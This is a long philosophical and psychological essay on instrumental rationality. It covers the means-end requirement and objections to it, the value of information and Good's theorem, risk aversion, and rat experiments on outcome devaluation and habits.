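A man wants to be happy, and wants money because he thinks it will make him happier. A certain job would pay him a lot but make him miserable. If the rule applies to his desire for money, it requires him to want the job. But he wants money only to be happier, and the job would make him less happy.

Defenders reply by limiting the rule to desires-as-ends. With the condition about attention included, the amended rule is:

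- Rationality requires that, if you desire E as an end and believe that M is a means to E, then you desire M. This applies only if you attend to the fact that M is a means to something you desire.

The man's end is happiness, and the job is not a means to happiness, so the rule no longer requires him to want it. The change also handles a case that the encyclopedia credits to Ryan Millsap. Kenny needs to bake a loaf and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette. Baking one giant loaf would be a way of baking a loaf, but it would use all the flour and leave none for the cake. If Kenny's end is the display, the amended rule does not require him to want the giant loaf.

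In practice, people often start from a desire-as-means because it saves time. Someone writing a shopping list starts with the lasagne they want to make that evening, without asking what end it serves. This is usually harmless, but it is also how people end up in well-paid jobs they hate. They keep asking what would bring in more money and forget to ask whether it would make them happier.

The rule also depends on what counts as a means. The encyclopedia describes a doctor who is certain to give a patient Drug 1, which will relieve the patient's pain. Drug 2 would cancel the effect of Drug 1, then combine with it to form a third drug that relieves the pain just as well. If the doctor gave both, Drug 2 would help cause the relief, but the patient would get relief without it, so there seems to be no reason to give it. If a means is something that would make the end more likely, Drug 2 is not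 a means, and a patient who wants relief need not want it.

### Hunger and death

John Broome and Ralph Wedgwood's objection combines several of these problems. A hungry person wants to stop being hungry and believes that killing themselves would achieve this. It seems absurd that rationality would require this person to want to kill themselves.

Defenders of the requirement reply that hardly anyone who is hungry thinks of death as a way to end their hunger, so the rule will seldom apply. If someone did think of it, they say, the rule would require only a very faint desire to die. And since the rule forbids only a combination, the person could satisfy it by no longer wanting to be rid of hunger and wanting to be full instead. Finally, people probably want to be rid of hunger only because of something else they want, such as to eat. The amended rule starts from that further desire, and death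 is not a means to eating.

The last answer is the best of these, but it depends on what the person wants as an end. Hunger can be painful, and the man in Hume's example could give no further reason for hating pain. If someone wants only the absence of pain, death would achieve that, and defenders would have to fall back on saying that the desire for death need only be faint. They might do better to say that most people want to live without pain, which they can't achieve by dying.

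### What is good about the end

A person may not always be able to tell what would count as a means until they know what they think is good about the end. Rory O'Connell (2024), in *Two Conceptions of Instrumental Thought*, defends a strong version of this idea against what he calls the "Theoretical Conception". On that view, whether one action is a means to another does not depend on what the agent thinks is good about the end, and someone could in principle find the right means without considering whether the end was worth pursuing. O'Connell argues that this leaves us unable to explain how people identify means at all. In his view, a person's reasons for acting help determine the content of their thoughts about means, because those reasons reveal what the person takes to be good about the end. He concludes that people must see their final ends as good in themselves to work out how to achieve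 them.

O'Connell had been developing the idea for some years. In the preface to his dissertation, *The Efficacy of the Good* (2018), he credits an article on Aristotle with the thought that someone without a good end cannot deliberate well, even about means.

Having every tooth pulled would end toothache. A patient who wants to be free of toothache would still not see this as a way to get what they want, because part of what they see as good about having no toothache is being able to eat in comfort. O'Connell can say that the patient's idea of the good has shaped what counts as a means. But the example fits the view he rejects just as well. The patient wants healthy teeth that do not hurt, and once we describe that end in full, ordinary facts about dentistry settle what would bring it about. The dentist can know those facts without sharing the patient's end, or even approving of it.

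Warren Quinn's man who switches on every radio he comes across is a harder case for both sides. He sees nothing good in doing this, yet he can apparently find the switch, so he seems able to identify a means without seeing his end as good. O'Connell could ask whether it would be enough for him to switch on a radio with the volume at zero or a dead battery. Someone who wanted to hear music would know the answer immediately, but this man could judge only by whether it relieved his urge.

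O'Connell is therefore most persuasive about vague ends. Someone who wants "a good career" or "a proper holiday" has to decide what matters about it before looking for means. A person's idea of what is good can determine which causal facts they need to know, but the facts are the same whatever anyone values.

### Doubts about the rule

Finlay doubts that there is any rule of reason about means and ends. In *Against All Reason?*, he proposes two tests for such a rule. People must be able to break it, and it must be obviously reasonable to expect them to follow it. He thinks no version of the rule passes both tests.

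He thinks rules that start from desires are too demanding. He imagines someone who values world peace but believes that the only means to it is to slaughter half the world's population. It would be unreasonable to require this person either to pursue the slaughter or to stop valuing peace, and they might not even be able to stop. The requirement on desire is weaker, since it does not require anyone to pursue the means. But it still requires this person to want the slaughter slightly or to stop wanting peace, and neither seems reasonable.

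Finlay accepts that it is reasonable to expect people who intend an end to intend whatever they believe is necessary for it, but he thinks nobody can fail to do so. Suppose someone in a dark room intends to spot the kitten, so as not to step on it, and believes the only way is to turn on the light, which they know will startle the fish. They do not intend to startle the fish, because that plays no part in seeing the kitten. But as long as they believe they need the light, aiming to see the kitten involves aiming to turn it on, so if they stop aiming to turn it on, they have stopped aiming to see the kitten.

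A smoker who has resolved to quit and then lights a cigarette seems to be a clear counterexample. Finlay replies that smoking one more cigarette today is compatible with quitting tomorrow, so the smoker has not rejected a necessary means. If the smoker had resolved never to smoke again, lighting the cigarette would show that they no longer held that resolution. Finlay says the same of Korsgaard's example of a woman who is determined to overcome her fear of roller coasters but walks away in terror when the time comes. He thinks that by then she no longer intends to ride.

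Raz agrees about simple ends. If someone makes no move to pick up the glass in front of them, it is hard to believe they are set on drinking from it now. But most ends involve many attitudes and habits that last for months or years, and one of these can fail while the others remain. A smoker who is ashamed of the cigarette in his hand and has already booked a session at a clinic may still have quitting as an end. Finlay answers that people also feel guilty about things they only wish they had resolved to do. That is true, but it does not explain why the smoker booked the session. Finlay also admits that someone can have an intention that slips their mind, and so miss a step they know is necessary. He prefers to call this a failure of memory rather than of practical reason.

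Raz has a different doubt. He thinks that people's reasons for taking means come from the value of the end, not from its being their end. Annabel has a two-year-old child but cares only about her career. She has a reason to feed the child, and therefore to buy food, even though feeding the child is not one of her ends. But a would-be murderer has no reason to buy poison, although murder is his end.

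Raz also asks what is wrong with people who ignore the means to ends they do have. He imagines a woman who has resolved to buy a car and knows she must make an offer for it, but says she never intends to. Raz describes this as a fault in her ability to act effectively, whether or not she ought to buy the car. He then argues that the faults behind such cases can also keep people from adopting ends. One teacher may be too weak-willed to write the comments he knows his students need, while another may be too weak-willed to start caring about teaching well, although he believes he should. Dithering can likewise prevent someone from taking a means or settling on an end. Raz concludes that instrumental rationality is a myth, because the same standards govern all practical thinking.

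He is probably right that the same weaknesses lie behind both kinds of failure, but his conclusion does not follow. Carelessness can cause mistakes in both spelling and arithmetic, yet the two have different rules. The fault in the woman's attitudes to the car is that they don't fit together, and we can see this without knowing whether weakness, dithering or something else is to blame.

Other sceptics say that whenever someone's attitudes fail to fit together in this way, at least one of them was already a mistake. The person should not have had the end, should not have held the belief, or should have intended the means anyway. The encyclopedia gives a case that makes this doubtful. Someone who needs a can of beans decides on the left one of two equally good cans but does not intend to reach for it, although they know they must do so to get it. Choosing that can was neither wrong nor compulsory,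 so it is hard to find a mistake except that the two attitudes don't fit.

In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan accepts that attitudes should fit together but denies that means and ends give practical thinking its order. Someone who knocks before entering a friend's room does so because, on that occasion, respecting the friend's privacy consists in knocking. It would misdescribe their thinking to say they chose knocking as a means to the goal of promoting privacy. The example is a good reason not to treat every practical thought as being about means, and it matches the difference between wanting something as an instance of an end and wanting it as a cause of one. Sylvan's account is less plausible for the vending machine, since having a drink does not consist in putting in a coin.

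Even if Finlay is right that no rule of reason requires people to take the means to their ends, people will still tell one another what they should do if they want something. In his example, someone says, "If you want to see a modern defense of rationalism, you should read" Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity*. Finlay thinks the speaker is telling a person who already wants such a book which one to read, rather than reporting a command of reason.

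## How strongly a means is wanted, and what information about it is worth

Defenders of the instrumental requirement say that a person need want a terrible means only faintly. That assumes that desires for means come in degrees, and a simple rule says what the degree is:

- pull of M = (strength of the desire for E) × (chance of E with M − chance of E without M) − (what M costs in other ends)

The chances are the ones the person believes in, and they must be chances that M would bring about E, not that M would be a sign of E. If the result is negative, the person would rather do without M.

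Suppose a patient has a pain that won't go away by itself, and relief is worth 100 to them. They think the cause is X with probability 0.6 and Y with probability 0.4. Treatment 1 cures only X, and treatment 2 cures only Y. Each has a downside of 20 from its expense and discomfort, and the patient can have only one.

| | If the cause is X | If the cause is Y | Before knowing the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
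| Treatment 1 | 80 | −20 | (0.6 × 100) − 20 = 40 |
| Treatment 2 | −20 | 80 | (0.4 × 100) − 20 = 20 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Relief is worth 100 to the patient whatever the cause turns out to be. At first they have some desire for either treatment, but more for treatment 1. If they learn that the cause is X, their desire for treatment 1 doubles to 80 and they want to avoid treatment 2. If they learn that it is Y, their desire for treatment 2 rises to 80 and they want to avoid treatment 1.

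### Motivational force and expected utility

Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, uses nearly the same rule to explain what moves people. The "motivational force" behind an action is the strength of a desire multiplied by how much the person expects the action to raise the chance of satisfying it. The action's drawbacks count as opposing forces from other desires, and the person acts only if the force in favour is greater.

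His 2009 version referred to the probability that the person can bring something about by acting. The later wording is clearer because it rules out crediting a means with what would have happened anyway. If a headache has a 90% chance of clearing up by itself and a pill would raise that to 95%, the pill should get credit for only 5 percentage points. The rule also explains why people attempt things that will probably fail. A basketball player who shoots from beyond halfway as time runs out knows that such shots rarely go in, but shooting slightly raises the chance of scoring and the player loses nothing by trying.

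Decision theorists usually work with expected utility instead. A utility is a number for how much someone values an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome if the person takes the action. In the blog post *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in which his sister has pneumonia. He assigns a utility of 1 to her living and 0 to her dying, and her chance of living is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. These are therefore also the expected utilities of giving the drug and withholding it. The difference, 0.6, is how strongly he wants penicillin according to the strength rule.

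So the rule and the formula rank the same action first, but Sinhababu's rule describes a psychological force, while expected utility is mainly a standard for rational choice. In the statistician Leonard Savage's version of expected utility, the numbers merely represent the preferences of someone whose choices are consistent enough.

Yudkowsky's main point is that the formula separates values from beliefs. It assigns utilities to outcomes and uses probabilities to connect actions to outcomes. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it is the cure, he would want to keep the drug away from his sister. Swapping the two probabilities would make penicillin's pull −0.6, but he would value her life exactly as before.

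Yudkowsky uses the distinction between the expected utility of an action and the utility of an outcome to argue against the claim that everyone is selfish. A philosopher says that a mother helps her son only because believing he is well makes her happy. Someone objects that a mother may die pushing her son out of the path of a truck. The philosopher answers that she must have attached a feeling of importance to that decision. Yudkowsky replies that this confuses the two kinds of utility. The mother did want to push her son more than she wanted to do anything else, but that is true of any action a person chooses, and it doesn't show whether the outcome she wanted was his survival or her own peace of mind.

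### What a test is worth

Suppose someone offers the patient a free test that always identifies the cause. Whatever it finds, the patient can choose the treatment that works and end up with 80. Without the test, the best they can expect is 40, so the test is worth 40 to them, a difference called the value of information.

The test does not change the expected value of either treatment taken alone. Treatment 1 will turn out to be worth 80 with a probability of 0.6 and −20 with a probability of 0.4, which still averages 40. The patient gains only because they can switch to treatment 2 if the cause is Y. There is a 0.4 chance of this, and switching would then make them 100 better off.

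Wanting the test is itself a desire-as-means, so its strength depends on the strength of the end:

| Value of relief | Best expected result without the test | Expected result with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 100 | 40 | 80 | 40 |

The test is worth nothing to someone indifferent to the pain, because they would refuse both treatments whatever it showed. Someone who values relief at 30 would also refuse both if they had to guess the cause, but one treatment would be worth having once the test showed the cause.

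The value of the test also depends on what else the patient can do. If they could have both treatments at once, they would be sure of relief, which is worth 60 after subtracting 40 for the treatments, so the test would add only 20. If they could try treatment 1 first, and treatment 2 only if that failed, the expected value would be (0.6 × 80) + (0.4 × 60) = 72, and the test would add only 8.

A less reliable test is worth less. A test that is right 80% of the time, whichever the cause, would raise the expected result to 60. A test that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing, although its results are evidence, because a result pointing to Y would only make the two causes equally likely, and the patient would have no reason to give up treatment 1.

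The same information can serve several decisions. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) studies a person who faces a second, separate decision. The information's total value is then the sum of its values for each decision. If knowing the cause would also help the patient decide whether to cancel a holiday, and was worth 10 for that decision, the value of the test would rise from 40 to 50. A second decision can't reduce the total, because at worst the information makes no difference to that decision.

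### Good's theorem

In a 1967 note, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility. Someone who gets free information before choosing should expect to do at least as well as if they chose at once, and better if there is some chance that the information will change their mind about what is best.

According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Good was answering a puzzle raised by the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse may have one chance of winning given who its jockey is, and another given that and much else. The puzzle is why a gambler should prefer the second figure if both are correct relative to the evidence behind them. Good answered that people who act on more evidence can expect to get more of what they want. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a similar argument in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had worked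 out another in a note he never published.

The proof needs only one mathematical fact, which Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, states briefly: the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. Someone who chooses now has to pick one option for every case. They average each option over the possible findings and take the best, which for the patient means the best of 40, 20 and 0. Someone who looks first can take the best option for each finding, and so can expect the average of those, which is (0.6 × 80) + (0.4 × 80) = 80. In symbols, where the E's are the possible findings and the A's are the options:

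- choosing now: max over A of Σ P(E) × EU(A given E)
- looking first: Σ P(E) × max over A of EU(A given E)

Good's theorem needs proving because a true piece of evidence can leave someone worse off, as Pettigrew (2024) shows in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*. A man thinks it equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy outside. Staying in is worth 8 to him, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, or 7 on average, so he would stay in. Then he learns that it isn't raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so he goes, finds that it is windy, and gets 6 instead of the 8 he would have had at home. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which implies only that, before looking, he should expect the gains to make up for such losses.

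The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Looking is free.
- The person will learn the true answer to a question that has exactly one true answer.
- They will revise their beliefs correctly. The probability they now give X, supposing that the test points to X, is the probability they will give it if the test does.
- They will then choose whatever has the highest expected utility.
- Looking changes neither the facts that matter nor the value of the options.

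The first of these fails most often. A test would not be worth having if it cost the patient more than 40, or if it were free but took up time they could spend on something better. Buchak notes in *Can it be Rational to have Faith?* (2012) that postponing a decision can have drawbacks too. She describes faith as ending the search for evidence and acting on what one has faith in, and argues that expected utility theory permits this when the drawbacks of searching further or waiting would be large enough.

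### When looking changes the outcome

Schwarz describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who prefers the novel for its suspense. A free plot summary would reveal the villain, and after reading it they would choose the biography, so they are better off not looking. A commenter on Schwarz's post suggested treating the spoiled and unspoiled novels as different options. That seems right, but the reader is still better off not looking, because looking removes the option they wanted most.

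Gathering information can also change the facts. Pruss (2026), in *Extending Good's Theorem to experiments and not just observations*, imagines someone who can bet tomorrow that a car has more than ten gallons of fuel. They could start the engine to read the gauge, but this would burn some of the fuel. Good's theorem covers finding out how things already are, so it does not directly cover experiments, which make something new happen.

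Pruss extends the theorem to harmless experiments. If the patient's test is painless and the result arrives in a sealed envelope, having the test and leaving the envelope shut is no worse than not having the test. By Good's theorem, the patient then can't expect to lose by opening the envelope. But this argument assumes that the experiment can be run without learning the result. Pruss points out that on some interpretations of quantum mechanics, observing produces the result, and he is unsure whether that is a technical problem or a deep one.

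Other people may react when someone gathers information. A dealer who sees a customer having a painting examined may guess that it is valuable and raise the price. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, credit the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that such reactions can leave people worse off.

In a variant of Newcomb's problem that Schwarz describes, the person may look inside the blue box before choosing, and the predictor has taken this offer into account. Under evidential decision theory, the person should refuse. Anyone who looked would take both boxes whatever they saw, so agreeing to look is a sign that the box is empty. Ahmed and Salow (2017), in *Don't look now*, suggest replacing "look before you leap" with the advice to make one's act depend on the answer to a question. Looking is rational only when it is a way of doing that. The patient's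 test easily meets this condition, because its purpose is to let the choice of treatment depend on the cause.

Pettigrew also describes a failure that comes from the kind of answer a person gets. A handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner will say "rose or teal" if it is either of those, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. A bet pays 3 if it is teal and loses 2 otherwise. Before asking, the bet is worth −⅓ on average, so it is better to decline. After either answer, teal seems to have an even chance and the bet seems to be worth ½, so a person who asks will take a bet they thought was bad before asking. This happens only if they take the answer at face value. Someone who knew how the owner chose his words would know that "teal or ochre" always means ochre. They would bet only after the other answer and could expect to gain ⅓ by asking. The problem therefore mainly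 affects people who can't tell how their evidence came to them.

### Caution about risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that rational people need not maximise expected utility and may give extra weight to the worst that could happen. Her formula, as set out in Campbell-Moore and Salow's *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (2019), starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds each successive improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. If the function is the chance itself, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use the square of the chance. To them, an even chance of $10 or nothing would be worth 0.25 × $10 = $2.50, so they would rather have $5 for certain.

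Caution often makes information more valuable. If the patient worries more about undergoing a treatment that fails, and so squares the chance of success, treatment 1 is worth only −20 + (0.36 × 100) = 16 to them. A perfect test would still guarantee 80, so it would be worth 80 − 16 = 64 to them instead of 40.

Things are different when a person already has a safe option that the information would lead them to give up. In an example from Campbell-Moore and Salow, someone holds one of 100 lottery tickets and has to choose between two prize schemes:

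| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe scheme | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Risky scheme | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose each dollar is worth the same to this person and they square the chances. The risky scheme is worth (0.99² × 1,000) + (0.1² × 1,000) = $990.10, so they prefer the safe one. Now someone offers to tell them whether their ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, the risky scheme is worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about $1,653, and they will switch to it. If it isn't, both schemes pay $1,000. Agreeing to be told is therefore the same as choosing the risky scheme, which they now think is worse. They should refuse, and would pay up to $9.90 not to know.

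Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, explains such cases by the risk of misleading evidence. Here, a person holding ticket 1 would be misled, since learning the truth that their ticket is among the first eleven would cost them $1,000. On expected-utility theory, the chance of being led to a better choice always makes up for this risk, but a cautious person may disagree.

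Buchak suggested that the pursuit of truth might still require people to gather evidence even when doing so is a bad way to get what they want. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this compromise fails because, if her kind of caution is rational, it should also apply to someone who aims only at accurate beliefs, and such a person may sometimes do well to avoid evidence. They leave open whether to accept that result or to conclude that the caution is irrational. *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance* accepts Buchak's model for the sake of argument and applies it to politics, arguing that members of dominant groups can be rational in staying ignorant of their own privileges. Whether a real case fits the model depends on whether the information would threaten something safe, as in the lottery, or remove a risk, as for the patient.

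The lottery player could also avoid the problem by deciding beforehand to keep the safe scheme whatever they learned, but the information would then be useless.

### When the chances are unknown

A similar problem arises for people who can't put exact figures on their beliefs. Pettigrew discusses an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. One bet wins if the next ball is yellow or black, and another wins if it is yellow or red. The first bet's chance of winning is exactly two thirds, while the second's could be anywhere from one third to one. Someone who judges each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning will choose the first.

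They can now find out whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the first bet wins only if the ball is black, and the urn may contain no black balls. The second wins only if the ball is red, which has a chance of at least one third, so they will switch to it. Looking would thus turn a bet with a known two-thirds chance of winning into one whose chance might be only one third.

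*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2015) drew attention to this kind of conflict between imprecise beliefs and the value of free evidence. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) gives a precise condition for when it arises among people who rank their options by the lowest expected value each might have. Free information can lower the value they can guarantee themselves if they have to act on what they learn, but not if they can choose a plan that ignores it. The paper points out that researchers who use these methods to decide what to study next are always free to ignore an inconclusive result.

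That is reassuring for a committee, which can write its plan down. The person at the urn is in a harder position, because once they know that the ball isn't yellow, they have to trust themselves to stick to the plan and keep a bet that now looks worse to them.

### What the rule leaves out

The strength rule treats a means as a single step, but most means involve several. The patient may have to ring a clinic, get an appointment and travel there before having treatment 1. Sinhababu suggests that the force of a desire for a means is the force of the desire it comes from, which avoids the double counting that worried Pruss. The chances at each step still matter. If ringing the clinic gives the patient a one in two chance of getting treatment 1, the pull of ringing is 0.5 × 40 = 20, less the bother of the call. A cost also no longer counts once the patient can't recover it. If they had already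 paid the full 20, going ahead with treatment 1 would have a pull of 60.

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky observes that the simple formula for expected utility goes straight from actions to outcomes, with no intermediate steps. He treats wanting a step, such as getting into the car, as a way to save time in planning, much as someone might write a shopping list by starting from the lasagne they want to make. This shortcut works only when the step leads to what the person wants, so someone going out for chocolate would not get into the car by ripping off its door with a steam shovel.

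The last part of the rule subtracts costs as if they were separate from the end, but a side effect can change how much the end is worth. Suppose the patient is a pianist who wants relief mainly in order to play tomorrow, and treatment 1 numbs the hands. The numbness takes away much of what made relief worth 100, so it can't be treated as just another cost to subtract from 100. It is then better to put a value on each complete outcome, such as being free of pain but unable to play, as the expected-utility formula does.

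The rule also assumes that people know how much they want things. London and Mohseni prove a counterpart of Good's theorem for people who don't. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange they have found. On reflection, the arborist realises they care about the seeds and the baker realises they care about the rind, so both can have what they want. London and Mohseni show that drawing such distinctions has positive expected value under broad conditions. The person must not expect reflection to make an option look better or worse on average, and must think it possible that two ways of carrying out the option will differ in value. Someone who can tell the two ways apart can choose the better one, which is much the same reason that information helps in Good's proof. The patient might find, on reflection, that they had been giving the same number to relief that leaves them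 alert and relief that leaves them drowsy.

The strength of a person's desires can vary even when they know what they want. Sinhababu describes Susie, who has decided to break up with Robert because he steals her money and spends it on cocaine. She knows exactly how he will plead and how blue his eyes are, but she changes her mind when she sees him, although she has learned nothing. Sinhababu's explanation is that vivid images of something a person wants strengthen the desire for it. Likewise, a patient may value relief at 100 when pain wakes them at three in the morning and at 30 over lunch. The rule can be right about each moment, but it doesn't determine which figure the patient should use when deciding whether to pay for a test.

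People also want information that is worth nothing by this measure. Sinhababu mentions partisans who study early results on election night to work out how many votes their side still needs, though voting has ended and they can no longer affect the outcome. He takes this to show that a desire directs people's attention to whatever might satisfy it, whether or not they can act. Some partisans may also want the information for its own sake. Similarly, a patient who no longer minded the pain would have no use for the test in choosing a treatment, but might still be curious about its cause.

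## Experiments that change the causal belief or the end separately

If a person acts because they desire an end and believe the action will bring it about, changing either the desire or the belief should change what they do. Psychologists have tested this mostly on rats, because an experimenter can control nearly everything a rat has learned about a lever. Once a hungry rat has learned to press a lever for food, an experimenter can either make the food disgusting while the lever works as before, or keep the food the same but deliver it just as often when the rat doesn't press. A rat that presses because it wants the food and believes that pressing will bring it should press less in either case, while a rat that presses merely because it sees the lever should carry on.

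The experimenter has to change the belief and the desire separately because the same behaviour can come from different combinations of the two. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, points out that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we already know what it thinks, and vice versa. A rat that stops pressing a lever for food may no longer want the food, or may no longer expect the lever to produce it.

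### Making the food unpleasant

Outcome devaluation means reducing how much an animal wants what its action produces. Adams and Dickinson published the best-known early experiment in 1981, and Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) describe it in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then paired eating the pellets with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After several pairings, the rats ate fewer pellets. When they next had access to the lever, they pressed it less than rats that had not learned to avoid the pellets.

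The lever produced nothing during this last stage, which psychologists call an extinction test. If pellets had arrived, the rats could have learned to stop pressing by getting something nasty when they pressed, and an animal might learn that way with no idea of what its actions bring about. But these rats had never pressed the lever and received a pellet they disliked. They had learned that pressing produced pellets, and later that the pellets were bad, and they seem to have combined the two facts.

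Such a result reverses the dentist pattern. When the rat stops wanting the pellets, it loses interest in the lever, although it has learned nothing new about what the lever does.

### Making the lever pointless

The other standard test, contingency degradation, leaves the reward unchanged but weakens its connection to the action. Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, trained 57 rats to press a lever for water. For each second, he set one probability of water if the rat pressed and another if it did not.

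To see why both figures matter, suppose a press has a 5% chance of producing water, and water never comes otherwise. If water then also has a 5% chance of arriving in any second when the rat does not press, pressing is still followed by water as often as before, but it no longer makes water more likely. By the rule that the pull of a means depends on how much it raises the chance of the end, the pull of pressing has fallen to zero.

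Hammond started all his rats on a strong connection between pressing and water. He then moved them to a weaker connection, to none, or to a negative one, in which pressing made water less likely. The rats pressed less as the connection weakened. Hammond noted that this could not be ordinary extinction, because when he removed the connection, he had not changed the chance that water would follow a press. The rats were apparently sensitive to how often water came when they did not press.

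This test does not isolate the belief perfectly, because rats that receive free water may also be less thirsty and so want water less. A cleaner design would give each rat two actions that earn different rewards and make only one of those rewards free. If the rat then neglected only the action whose reward was now free, a general loss of thirst would not explain it.

Experimenters can go further and use an "omission schedule", in which an action prevents the reward, so food comes only if the animal holds back. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that pecked at a small visual signal because it had learned that the signal meant food was coming. Once each peck cancelled the food, the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. Food then followed the signal again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

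Allen and Bekoff suggested that an animal in this position might reasonably believe that its action brings food, because it still gets food some of the time. In one experiment, chicks that kept approaching a food bowl came to get food about 30% of the time. Heyes and Dickinson replied that the timing of the pigeon's pecks counts against this explanation. The pigeon resumed pecking after trials on which it had been fed without pecking. If it had been acting on a belief that pecking brings food, those trials should have made it less inclined to peck. The signal seems to have triggered the pecks directly, regardless of whether they brought food.

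### The belief and desire criteria

In 1990 Heyes and Dickinson proposed that nobody should explain an animal's action by beliefs and desires without experimental evidence that the two had combined rationally to produce it. The animal must show that it knows how its action is related to the outcome (the belief criterion) and that it wants the outcome (the desire criterion). *Hierarchical Action Control* similarly counts an action as goal-directed only if it changes both when its causal relation to its consequences changes and when the value of those consequences changes.

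The chapter *Actions and Habits* (2018) sets a stricter criterion for belief than we would get by using devaluation to test only desire and contingency degradation to test belief. Devaluation has to affect the action because of what the animal has learned about the action's results. A rat might press less after being ill simply because the whole box now seems unpleasant, and that would not involve any belief about pressing.

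Robert Rescorla's experiments in the 1990s help to exclude this possibility. He trained hungry rats to press a lever and to pull a chain, one of which earned food pellets and the other a sucrose solution. After he paired one of these foods with illness, the rats cut back on the action that had earned it. Both actions took place in the same box, so a general dislike of the box would have reduced both. Still, a lever that had earned the food now paired with illness might have come to remind the rat of that food, much as the signal drew the pigeon's pecks, and the rat might have avoided the lever without any thought of what pressing would do.

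### What devaluation changes

Outcome devaluation is supposed to change what an animal wants without changing its beliefs about causes. Whether it does depends on how illness makes a rat avoid sucrose. The rat may have acquired a new belief, that sucrose leads to illness, while its basic aversion to illness stayed the same. Or the illness may have changed how the rat reacts to the taste.

Balleine and Dickinson tested these explanations in 1991. If sucrose had become a warning, a single pairing with illness should be enough to reduce pressing. If the rat had to find out that it now disliked the taste, the pairing should have no effect until the rat tasted sucrose again. Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats in one session and made some of them ill straight afterwards. Of the rats made ill, only those that had since tasted sucrose again pressed less in the extinction test. They called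 this "incentive learning", meaning that the animal learns how good or bad something is by consuming it.

A change from hunger to thirst works in a similar way. Dickinson and Dawson found in the late 1980s that thirst led rats to work harder for a sugary drink than for dry food only if they had already consumed both rewards while thirsty. An experimenter who did not know this might conclude that the rats were not acting on a desire. Heyes and Dickinson acknowledge that when behaviour does not change, the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing.

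Rescorla's rats are an exception, since they performed the action less without tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues thought the difference depended on how close the action was to the food. In one of their experiments, 16 thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. Straight after the session, half received an injection that made them ill. The others received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sucrose. The next day, the rats injected straight after the session performed the second action less than the others did, but they did not perform the first action less. In another experiment, all the rats became ill, and tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action but had no effect on the second.

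This result is odd if a desire for the food passes back from each step to the one before. The first action was useful only because it made the second one work, so a rat with less reason to do the second should have had less reason to do the first. Balleine and colleagues suggest that actions right beside the food depend on a simpler process, in which cues for the food attract or repel the animal directly. If so, only the earlier action is a good test of whether a rat takes means to ends.

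None of this shows that a rat wants sucrose as an end. Like Hume's man who stops longing for a fruit, a rat that finds sucrose disgusting may have learned only that sucrose no longer supplies something else it wants. The desire criterion requires that the animal act for the sake of the food, which it can do whether it wants the food as an end or as a means.

### Habits

Some actions persist after their outcome has been devalued. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, gives the example of switching on a light. A person may do it because they want to read, or out of habit when they walk into a dark room. If it is a habit, they may go on flicking the switch for days after it has broken. Nelson also quotes a man from a diary study who was going to the garage to get his car out when he passed his gardening things and stopped to put on his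 boots and jacket, as if to work in the garden.

In a 1980 experiment, Adams trained rats for five days to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then made the pellets unpleasant. When the lever no longer produced pellets, these rats pressed it as much as rats that still liked the pellets. Adams then let the lever produce pellets again, and the rats with the aversion pressed less. So they did dislike the pellets, but this had not affected their pressing in the first test.

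Researchers later found that moderately trained rats work less for a food they no longer want, but rats trained for a long time tend to keep pressing the lever. The usual explanation is that repetition strengthens a direct link between seeing the lever and pressing it, until the link can produce the press without a desire for food. According to *Actions and Habits*, the two kinds of control can also operate together, which would explain why rats often press less after devaluation without stopping altogether.

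Length of training is only part of the explanation. In Nelson's experiments, rats became insensitive to devaluation as their rate of pressing steadied. When he disrupted well-practised pressing by changing the size of the reward or the way rats earned it, they became sensitive to the food's value again despite their training. If the same is true of people, a change in price might lead a shopper who always buys the same coffee without thinking to consider whether they still like it.

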